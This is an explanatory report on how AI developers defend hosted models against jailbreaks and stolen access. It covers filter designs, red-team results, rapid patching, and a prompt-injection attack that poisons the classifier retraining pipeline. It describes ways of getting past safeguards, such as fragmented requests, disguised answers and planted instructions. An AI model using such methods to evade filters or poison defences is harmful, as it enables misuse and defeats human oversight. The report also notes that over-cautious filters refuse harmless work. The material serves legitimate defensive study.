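# How AI developers respond when access to a deployed model is compromised

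## What can be compromised, and the two ways to respond

Companies that build large AI models mostly sell access to them rather than copies. Customers send questions over the internet to servers run by the company or a cloud partner, where the model produces answers to send back. The most capable models can help with dangerous work, such as exploiting software flaws or handling pathogens, so developers train them to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers automatically, and check who their customers are. Some people get past these safeguards. Others steal a paying customer's credentials or obtain a copy of the model. The developer's options afterwards depend largely on which of these happened.

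A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The person doing it may have a valid account and have stolen nothing, but the model's answers are the problem. Many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests, though researchers define the term differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, uses it for a technique that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that the model gives the answer an unrestricted model would give.

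Stolen access is a different problem, because the filters may be working as designed while the developer is wrong about who is using the model. An API key is a secret string that identifies a paying customer's software to the model, so a thief who has it looks like the customer. A leaked password works the same way, and someone who opens an account under a false name is similarly disguised. The two problems can overlap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets some users reach models whose output its classifiers do not restrict. A thief with one of those users' credentials might not need a jailbreak.

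Losing the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, is worse because whoever holds them can run the model on other machines and alter it.

### How a hosted model is served

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, so users never hold the weights, and every request passes several points where the developer can step in. Clymer and colleagues describe one such arrangement for a hypothetical developer. The customer opens an account and goes through an identity check, which makes it harder to return under another name after a ban. Software that uses the account identifies itself with an API key. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, screens each request and rejects harmful ones. The rest go to the model, which is itself trained to refuse harmful requests. An output classifier then examines the request and answer together and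 can block the answer. The system logs whatever the classifiers block, and these logs are used to decide when to act against an account. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The developer can therefore close an account, stop a key from working (revocation), retrain a classifier or the model, or switch the model off.

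Commercial deployments add slower checks that run after the answer has gone out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists offline detection alongside refusals and classifiers, and describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Anthropic likewise runs classifiers in real time and more powerful ones offline to look for jailbreaks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) explains why developers don't run the powerful checks on everything immediately: users want to see answers as the model writes them, thorough review takes computing power, and human review is slow. So a developer may find out that an answer was harmful only after the user has read it.

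Little of this works when the user holds the weights. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests such systems, notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and that users can disable any accompanying monitoring models. The developer also can't fix a weakness it discovers later, because the model no longer runs on its servers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same institute, Davies (2025) said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models on purpose, but a thief who copied a closed model's weights would be in much the same position, and nobody could recall the copy. Developers therefore have to protect the weights before they are stolen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions encryption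 and tighter access controls on Astra's checkpoints, the saved files that contain the weights.

### Repelling and recovery

Repelling an attack means making it fail or require too many resources. Recovery means detecting an attack that succeeded, closing the gap and limiting the damage. Both are long-standing security practices for stolen keys, since developers guard their keys and revoke any that leak. Recovery is newer for jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues contrasted the usual goal of a fixed system that resists every possible jailbreak with an approach in which the developer watches for new jailbreaks and quickly adapts the defences after seeing a few examples. A change to a deployed model or its classifiers that blocks a known jailbreak is called a patch, as in ordinary software.

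Recovery matters because, developers say, repelling does not work every time. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider", and said that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model.

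Anthropic had an interest in claiming that some jailbreaks are unavoidable, because it was disputing a government order that had forced it to withdraw a model over a reported jailbreak. But other evidence supports the claim. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. Peng and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that attackers had publicly broken state-of-the-art defences within hours of release, and that a decade of research on the similar problem in computer vision had made only limited progress.

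Repelling attacks can make them take more time and money, and the amount needed has risen a lot. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak against one of them; the other took more than 7 hours and required a new technique. In FAR.AI's July 2026 test, an attack that worked across every tested domain cost $58 to develop against xAI's Grok 4.5, and one against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

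That is a real achievement, and "every model breaks" is now a less complete description than it was in 2025, but the models are still some way from safe. FAR.AI's headline figures are based on a low-effort attacker using its toolkit, and for some models skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Fourteen thousand dollars would deter a bored amateur but is a small expense for an organised criminal group.

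Repeated attempts can also defeat a defence that stops most single attempts. OpenAI reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. This is not an estimate of Astra's actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI places further classifiers around the model. But the effect of repetition explains why OpenAI's system card also includes a harsher test against attackers who adapt over several turns. If the attacker is allowed *n* attempts, the model passes only if all *n* fail.

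Developers therefore do both. Anthropic said it aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive, and to use monitoring to detect and shut down the attacks that succeed. It also began requiring 30-day retention of customer data for that model so that staff could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy had real downsides with customers.

### The exposure window

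The exposure window lasts from when a bypass first works until the fix is in effect everywhere. It has four parts, and a developer can be quick at one and slow at another.

A developer must detect a compromise before it can respond, and it loses time until it does. Piet (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, found that automated detectors trained at a single point in time did poorly against newer jailbreaks. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels, with no new human labelling, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1% (one harmless request in a thousand wrongly flagged). This works because universal jailbreaks evolve slowly, so last week's detector can still label most of this week's attacks. To detect novel techniques, Piet proposed testing whether they get a model to respond to prompts already known to be harmful. Outsiders can also help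 find flaws if the developer pays for reports. Peng and colleagues noted that monitoring has the best chance of catching a flaw in time when most of the people who discover flaws are benevolent and use techniques similar to those of malicious users.

A patch may block harmless requests along with harmful ones, and withdrawing a model takes it away from every customer. Clymer and colleagues gave their hypothetical developer one month, a figure they called arbitrary, to correct a deployment after identifying a rising risk. In that time, the developer could improve the safeguards or consult others before restricting access.

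Patching can be fast. The same hypothetical developer adds newly found jailbreaks to its training data and updates both the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. But in a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic allowed for some that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and would take a long time to patch. For those, the quick options are to restrict access or withdraw the model.

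Finally, the fix has to reach every copy, and large models often run on several companies' clouds. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after its suspension, it announced a date for its own platforms but promised only to re-enable Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's as quickly as possible. A patch that needs a separate rollout on each platform could also arrive at different times. Where users hold the weights themselves, the fix may never reach every copy.

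A toy calculation shows why the window deserves as much attention as the strength of the filters. The numbers here are invented for illustration and come from no source. Suppose attackers breach a model's safeguards 4 times a year, each breach stays open for 10 days, and people misuse the model 5 times on each of those days:

4 breaches × 10 days × 5 misuses a day = 200 misuses a year.

Better filters that halve the number of breaches reduce the total to 2 × 10 × 5 = 100. Keeping the same filters but responding twice as fast also reduces it to 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. By this measure the two improvements are equally good, so the developer should spend its money on whichever is cheaper.

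Halving the number of breaches and halving the window reduce misuse equally only if misuse arrives at a steady rate. Suppose a technique spreads by word of mouth, so that there is 1 misuse on the first day, 2 on the second and 10 on the tenth. Each breach then produces 55 misuses, and the year's four breaches produce 220. Halving the number of breaches reduces the total to 110, while halving the window to five days reduces it to 60, because most of the misuse happens in the last five days.

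It also depends on every misuse doing the same small amount of harm, and this is the assumption that matters most. Imagine one attacker who needs a single answer and another who needs seven days of continuous access to finish a project. Both are present from the first day of every breach, and both start afresh each time. The number of times a year that each succeeds, again with invented figures, is:

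| Breaches per year and length | Needs one answer | Needs seven days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 breaches of 10 days | 4 | 4 |
| 2 breaches of 10 days | 2 | 2 |
| 4 breaches of 5 days | 4 | 0 |

The faster response is far better than the stronger filter against the attacker who needs a week. It doesn't help against the attacker who needs one answer, since the damage is done on the first day, though it would still shut out a similar attacker who turned up on day six. The zero in the table would also no longer hold if an attacker kept what he had learned and resumed at the next breach, because he would finish the seven-day project during the second window.

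Peng and colleagues set the same limit on their own proposal. They wrote that relying solely on rapid response may be inadequate where a single output can directly cause substantial harm, and that it suits cases where an attacker needs a long series of exchanges. They added that it also matters whether people try a jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, before they use it for anything dangerous. If they do, the developer gets a warning before serious harm occurs.

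Clymer and colleagues estimated how quickly a developer needs to respond. They simulated a deployment in which novices make lengthy attempts to cause large-scale harm and a universal jailbreak then defeats the safeguards overnight. In their example, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable threshold, so they judged the one-month response sufficient. That month starts when the developer identifies the problem, which leaves about two months to notice it. They also assumed that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try to cause harm. This seems doubtful for a technique that spreads widely online, and a surge of new attempts would shorten the three months.

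If a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a response that takes a month is too slow. They thought a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards quickly enough in such cases, and left that problem to future work. When an attacker needs only one answer, the developer has to rely on filters that can block the first request.

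## Filters built to withstand jailbreaks: Constitutional Classifiers

To block the first request, a filter must detect new kinds of attack. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented attempt to build such a filter, and they provide the best argument for repelling jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for input and one for output, designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because they expected a novice to need detailed, correct answers at nearly every step of making such a weapon, without being able to tell when an answer was wrong. A jailbreak that works only occasionally would therefore be of little use to a novice.

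### How the classifiers are made

The process starts with what Anthropic calls a constitution, a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the forbidden entries include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed entries include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. The allowed entries are there to limit false positives. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a constitution that allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

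A language model then turns the list into training examples. The researchers used a "helpful-only" model, trained to be useful but not to refuse, so it will write the harmful examples too. It produces questions for every category on the list, with both harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out any refusals.

Real attackers rarely ask plainly, so the researchers rewrote the examples the way an attacker would. They translated them, paraphrased them, applied known jailbreak techniques and combined several of these changes. They also gave the helpful-only model descriptions of known techniques and asked it to invent new attacks, including some that unfold over a long conversation. They then added many harmless questions. In their tests, more rewriting methods and more training data generally made the classifiers better at catching attacks. If a new threat appears, the developer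 can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

The input classifier learns to block harmful requests. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, since the output classifier could miss a coded answer. After the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

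Training the output classifier is awkward, because each label describes a whole answer and the first half of a harmful answer may be innocent. Sharma and colleagues used a prediction that changes during training:

p = (1 − ω) × (score at this token) + ω × (highest score so far)

The scores are probabilities, and ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At the start, the classifier learns from every token separately, which keeps training stable. Once ω reaches 1, only the highest score so far counts, which matches how the filter works in use, where a single high score ends the answer.

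### The tests of 2025

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding security flaws. Over two months, 183 active participants tried to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but warned that this may be too high because it relies on self-reported hours. Of the 113 reports submitted, none contained all ten answers at even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and none contained more than five at full detail.

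However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that refuses so much should be hard to get past, but it would be too restrictive to use as a product.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. The output classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error then let up to 128 more tokens through. The fault was in the software around the classifier, so retraining the classifier would not have helped.

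The researchers then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and recalibrated thresholds. This time, Anthropic tested the system with 10,000 jailbreak prompts generated by software. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of them succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power to run the model. The refusal increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for harmless questions about chemistry.

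The 2025 paper describes a filter that withstood human attackers but was unusable, and a more practical one that had faced only automated attacks. Anthropic let people attack a chemical-weapons version of the second filter in a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. It counted 339 entrants, who held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants, a little over 1%, did so in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, which needed changes for some of the questions and parts of the answer fed in for the last. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

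Anthropic argued that real attackers would have a harder time. Entrants learned from an automated grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who kept setting off the filter and retrained the classifiers on the jailbreaks they had found. Both points are fair, but the challenge favoured the defence in other ways. The largest single prize was $20,000, and entrants had only a week, while a well-funded group could spend months.

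Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked its recruited attackers for a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The results give his view some support, since in nine of the 113 reports the jailbreak drew answers to at least seven of the ten questions at half detail.

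Sharma and colleagues defend their classifiers by arguing that dangerous projects have many steps. In a model they called illustrative, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They said that treating the steps as independent was a simplification. The result also depends on how many steps the attacker needs help with. Someone who already knows eight of the ten needs only two answers, and the chance of getting both is 0.6², or 36%. The argument therefore works for complete novices but much less well for a trained chemist who is stuck on one problem.

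### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that attackers soon found in the pair of classifiers. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless text, so that the input classifier missed the request but the model reassembled it. They could also have the model answer in disguised language, which looked innocent to an output classifier that never saw the question.

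These tricks make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but only 49% under one attack that broke requests up and disguised the answers, and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues didn't find this very reassuring, because if two attacks differ that much, somebody can probably find a third that reduces the model's performance less.

They responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the model's answer together with the question that produced it. It was harder to fool but needed about 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce the computation, they used a small classifier to screen all traffic and sent only what it flagged, about a tenth of the total, to the larger one. The small classifier can be overly sensitive because its flags only lead to a second check.

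The last change replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers to produce a harm score. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to produce the activations anyway. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, so combining the two catches more than either does alone. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them on to a separate classifier. The system decides those cases by adding 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's.

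The researchers paid people to attack each design. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious breaches | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair, input and output | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
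| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large saving in computing power matters because a filter that uses little of it can run on all traffic. The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the old pair of classifiers had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

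The robustness figures rest on very few breaches. If the final system were as easy to break as the old pair, attackers making 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious breaches on average. Assuming the finds are independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the two-stage system, they would find 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time. The data are good evidence that the filter now uses far less compute without being obviously weaker. It is plausibly stronger too, but a single observed breach is too little data to establish that.

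In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Paid testers had also found none in the two-stage system. But Cunningham and colleagues noted in a footnote that expert attackers outside the reward scheme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Four companies' models under the same attacks

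All of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own filters. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 with the same attacks in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full account of the FAR.AI comparison. They collected 67 techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate. They then combined the techniques into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced attacker assembled the other 500 by hand.

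The researchers tested attacks on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Testing every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so they worked in three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on half of eight goals in a domain, then on half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 goals in the domain and had to meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

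Random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hand-built set produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, so more than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok worked across at least one whole domain. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had none, like Fable 5 and Sol. The automated grader missed nearly a quarter of the real successes in a sample that people checked, so the counts for the weak models are probably too low, and a borderline jailbreak of a strong model could have scored below the 75% threshold. But the gap between hundreds and none is too large for grading errors to explain.

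Timm and colleagues attributed the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and gave Constitutional Classifiers as an example. They tested each product as a whole, though, so they couldn't separate the filters' effect from that of the model's own training. Sharma and colleagues had done that for an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a sample of their recruited attackers' queries, the model's trained refusals alone let 14% of attacks through. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers came from the over-cautious prototype, but the breakdown suggests that the filters stop most of the attacks that get past the model's training.

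The comparison also left out false positives. It counted only the attacks that got through, so a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly. Anthropic gave Fable 5's filters a wide safety margin, and OpenAI made a similar choice for Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI conceded that this causes friction for harmless users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) adds that a stronger model may review a high-risk answer before the user gets it, and that the preview version could delay or block legitimate work.

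### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI's test was static, meaning that the researchers fixed every attack, including the follow-up messages, before the model saw any of it. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, in which software repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's responses. They wrote that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress, but that running them across all 360 goals would have cost too much. A static test can show that a model is weak, but a model that resists every attack in the test might still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

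The two kinds of test can give very different results, as they did for GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. The technology news site The Decoder reported that experts at the UK AI Security Institute built one in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. FAR.AI may therefore have tested the model after OpenAI had blocked that jailbreak, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

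The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's disclosures. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and they didn't appear to make the model less capable. Older jailbreaks had weakened the models they were used on, but Timm and colleagues cited recent research in which this damage disappears as models improve.

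OpenAI reproduced the attacks that the institute had reported and added mitigations. It also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip (about 80 years on a single chip), and said the search would continue after launch. OpenAI published its account of this work on 9 July 2026, before FAR.AI attacked Sol in the week of 13 July. FAR.AI's clean result is consistent with OpenAI having just fixed the model's known weaknesses. But the institute had kept finding weaknesses in round after round, which suggests there were more to find.

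Results like these also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the earlier document, reports that ChatGPT's paying users got a newer version of Sol on 6 August, while OpenAI's coding tool Codex kept the July one. FAR.AI's July result applies only to the version it tested.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that adversaries usually develop new attacks on defences that used to work. The case for filters is that they make this take longer, and the evidence for that is good. It is harder to say how much longer, because the large totals add up the hours of everyone who tried. The 3,700 hours of the public challenge include the time of hundreds of people who made no progress, while the winner needed less than a week. When Cunningham and colleagues attacked the old pair of classifiers again, four jailbreaks answered every target question, and the people who found them reported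 taking an average of 27 hours each. A developer should plan around the best attacker it is likely to face. Getting past the filter seems to take that attacker days of work, or hours if he has the institute's skills.

Even a few days of work can expose an attacker if the developer is watching. Entrants in the public challenge averaged nearly 900 chats each. Anthropic let them continue because it wanted the results, but a customer who sent hundreds of suspicious requests about chemical weapons would normally lose his account long before he found something that worked. The search methods that FAR.AI left out can also expose an attacker, since they query the target repeatedly. An attacker can spread his attempts over many accounts, but he has to obtain them first. This is probably the strongest argument for using filters against people who adapt, because even a filter that eventually fails gives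 the developer many failed attempts to notice.

Attackers can avoid some of the work of defeating these filters in two ways. First, an attacker who can't jailbreak Fable 5 may not need to, if a model as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.5 has enough knowledge for his purpose. One developer can't do much about that. Second, attackers can share jailbreaks. The first attacker may spend a week finding a universal jailbreak, but anyone he gives it to can use it without repeating that work.

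## Patching from a few examples: the Rapid Response experiment

When attackers share a jailbreak, the developer can block it before most of them use it. In November 2024, Peng and colleagues tested how well this works when the developer has seen only a few successful attacks. They called the approach jailbreak rapid response. Later work on patching classifiers from a few examples builds on their paper.

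A classifier trained on one example may learn to recognise only that exact prompt, so an attacker who rewords it gets through again. The researchers therefore had a language model write many similar attacks, a step they called proliferation, and fitted the defence to those as well. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also train on invented attacks, but those start from a written list of forbidden topics, whereas Rapid Response starts from an attack that somebody has used.

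### Turning one attack into a thousand

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, a successful jailbreak and a different harmful request. They asked it to summarise the jailbreak's strategy and then use that strategy to write a new prompt for the second request. They also wrote the opening words of its reply, which made it less likely to refuse. For each type of attack they made 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over many harmful requests.

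Some attempts to copy attacks produced useless results. One copy of an encoded attack decoded to a muddled question about getting into a secure network. Another was a harmless question about how to build an emergency warning signal from household items. A classifier trained on examples like that, labelled as attacks, could learn to block ordinary questions.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the generated examples:

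- **Guard Fine-tuning** retrains the input classifier on the real and generated attacks, mixed with an equal number of harmless requests. The researchers then reset the classifier's threshold so that it refused the same share of requests as before. This stops it from catching more attacks simply by blocking more of everything.
- **Regex** uses text patterns, like an advanced search function. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a pattern for each attack, and software checks that the pattern matches the attack and none of a set of harmless requests. The model gets up to five tries. The finished system blocks any request that matches at least one pattern.
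- **Embedding** converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fits a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to separate attacks from harmless requests. Each harmless request counts five times as much as an attack, which discourages false positives.
- **Guard Few-shot** involves no training. When a request arrives, the system finds the five most similar attacks in its collection and shows them to the classifier as examples.
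- **Defense Prompt** doesn't block anything itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a short reminder about ethical guidelines for each known attack and revises it until the target model refuses the attack but still answers a harmless question. When a new request resembles a known attack, the system adds that attack's reminder to the end of it.

### The benchmark

The researchers built a test called RapidResponseBench to compare the five. Its target models are OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Meta's Llama Guard 2, an input classifier, screens the requests to all three.

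The attacks come from six families that other researchers had published. In one, a second model keeps rewording a request until the target answers it. The others hide the request inside a writing or programming task, get the model to answer with a warning instead of refusing, fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, lead up to the request over a long conversation, or encode it.

Each family also has a held-out variant that the defender never sees. For example, the coded attack's variant uses a different code, and the long conversation's variant disguises the user's messages. These variants stand in for attackers who adjust a technique after the developer blocks it.

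The researchers ran every attack on 100 harmful requests to produce examples for the defender, on another 100 to test attacks of the same kind, and on a third 100 to test the variants. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer, using Llama 3 70B as the judge. To check for false positives, they counted refusals on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations from which its creators had removed inappropriate content.

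### What the patches achieved

Guard Fine-tuning did best. Given one example from each family, it cut the success rate of new attacks from the same families by an average of 99.6%. It cut the success rate of the held-out variants by 93.6%.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attempts succeed before the patch, so 1,000 attempts produce 500 harmful answers. After the patch, 1,000 attempts with the familiar attack would produce 2 harmful answers, and 1,000 with the unseen variants would produce 32. Both are large improvements, but if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them would succeed at least once about 4% of the time with the familiar attack (1 − 0.998²⁰) and about 48% of the time with the variants (1 − 0.968²⁰).

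The factor of 240 is also less precise than it looks. The test of familiar attacks used three models, six attack families and 100 requests, so it contains at most 1,800 attempts. If half of those succeeded at first, fewer than four would still succeed after a 240-fold reduction, and a few more successes would halve the factor. The factor of 15 is based on a larger number of attacks that still succeeded, and it is more relevant to a developer whose attackers adapt.

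Regex came second on familiar attacks, cutting their success rate by a factor of more than 15 after one example per family. It did noticeably worse on the variants, as expected of a method that matches text. Embedding also lost much of its effect on the variants. Guard Few-shot kept more of its effect, and Defense Prompt sometimes did better on the variants than on the familiar attacks, though neither matched Guard Fine-tuning. All five methods reduced the success rates of both familiar attacks and variants.

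All five methods also refused more harmless WildChat requests than the original system, by a margin the researchers considered acceptable. Guard Fine-tuning added very few refusals, which may be partly because the harmless requests used in training also came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that Llama Guard 2 had probably not seen WildChat before, so retraining may have partly adapted it to that collection. Customers who ask other kinds of questions might see more refusals.

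### More examples or a better generator

Most of the defences improved as the defender saw more real attacks from each family, but a single example per family gave Guard Fine-tuning and Regex most of their effect against familiar attacks. A developer using either method therefore has little reason to wait for a second report before starting on a patch.

Generating more imitations of known attacks helped some defenses much more than others. The researchers gave Guard Fine-tuning one real example per attack family and varied the number of imitations. With no imitations, they repeated the real example to keep the training set at its usual size, and the average success rate over familiar attacks and variants was 12%. With 1,000 attempts at imitation per family, it fell to about 1.3%, roughly a ninefold improvement. Regex and Embedding improved about twofold. Defense Prompt did better than Guard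 Fine-tuning or Regex without imitations, but it hardly improved with them.

Using a better model to generate the examples helped less than generating more of them. The researchers tried models with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (weights). For Guard Fine-tuning, going from the weakest generator to the strongest reduced the attack success rate by about 40%, though the improvement was uneven. The other defences barely benefited. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore probably generate more examples before paying for a better generator.

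### What has to be true in practice

The benchmark gives the defender examples of the attack. In real use, somebody has to notice the attack first, and the experiment doesn't measure how long that takes. It also assumes that the developer's slower checks, which run after an answer has gone out, will identify harmful answers. If those checks miss a jailbreak, it never reaches the generating model.

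For a patch to work, later attacks also have to resemble the ones the developer has seen. The researchers call their held-out variants "out-of-distribution", a term for data unlike the training data, but each variant modifies a family the defender already knows. The main results don't measure how well a patch for six families works against a seventh. I'd guess it would do very little, unless the new technique shares features with an old one. The researchers also generated the test attacks beforehand, so nobody revised an attack after the patched classifier had blocked it. They expected real attackers to keep adapting, and a developer would therefore have to repeat the process many times.

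Rapid response also works only if the attack doesn't do its harm on first use, because a patch can't undo an answer the model has already given. Peng and colleagues wrote that a developer needs clear procedures and a way to train, test and release updates quickly. Retraining the classifier takes one pass through about 12,000 examples, which is a small job for a company that trains large models. Checking that the new classifier hasn't started blocking customers' legitimate requests may well take longer.

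### Poisoning the reports

Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the process might find ways to exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that one way is prompt injection. The generating model has to read text written by attackers, who can put instructions in it, and language models sometimes follow instructions in text they are only supposed to process.

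An attacker plants extra text in a jailbreak and lets the developer find it. The jailbreak looks genuine because it still works when the developer checks it. The planted text makes the generating model write examples that the attacker has chosen. Those examples enter the training data with the label "attack", and the retrained classifier learns to misclassify some inputs.

Huang and colleagues write that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its AI Safety Level 3 protections, described in a May 2025 report. Huang lists Anthropic among his affiliations, which makes the claim more credible. But the experiments used Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifier as a stand-in for a commercial system. Google's Gemini models wrote the imitation jailbreaks because the GPT and Claude models refused. The training set contained 3,000 generated attacks and 3,000 harmless requests. The attacker could alter some of the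 reported jailbreaks but had no control over the harmless requests or the labels.

The attacker needed 18 of the 900 reported jailbreaks to poison 1% of this training set, which was enough to make the classifier block harmless questions selectively. The classifier blocked 100% of multiple-choice questions and 98% of questions about professional law when the attacker targeted each of these categories. Across five targeted subjects, it blocked an average of 77.8% of questions, compared with 4.7% for other subjects. An attacker could use this to disrupt one kind of work, or to make a model refuse questions that mention a particular company.

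The effect on ordinary requests overall is less clear because the paper gives inconsistent figures. Its introduction reports false positive rates of up to 88% with 1% poisoning, while the relevant chart's caption gives 39% to 50% with 5% poisoning. Rates this high would make a classifier unusable, but a developer would probably notice the problem before release. A classifier that blocks questions about one narrow subject, however, could pass a general test.

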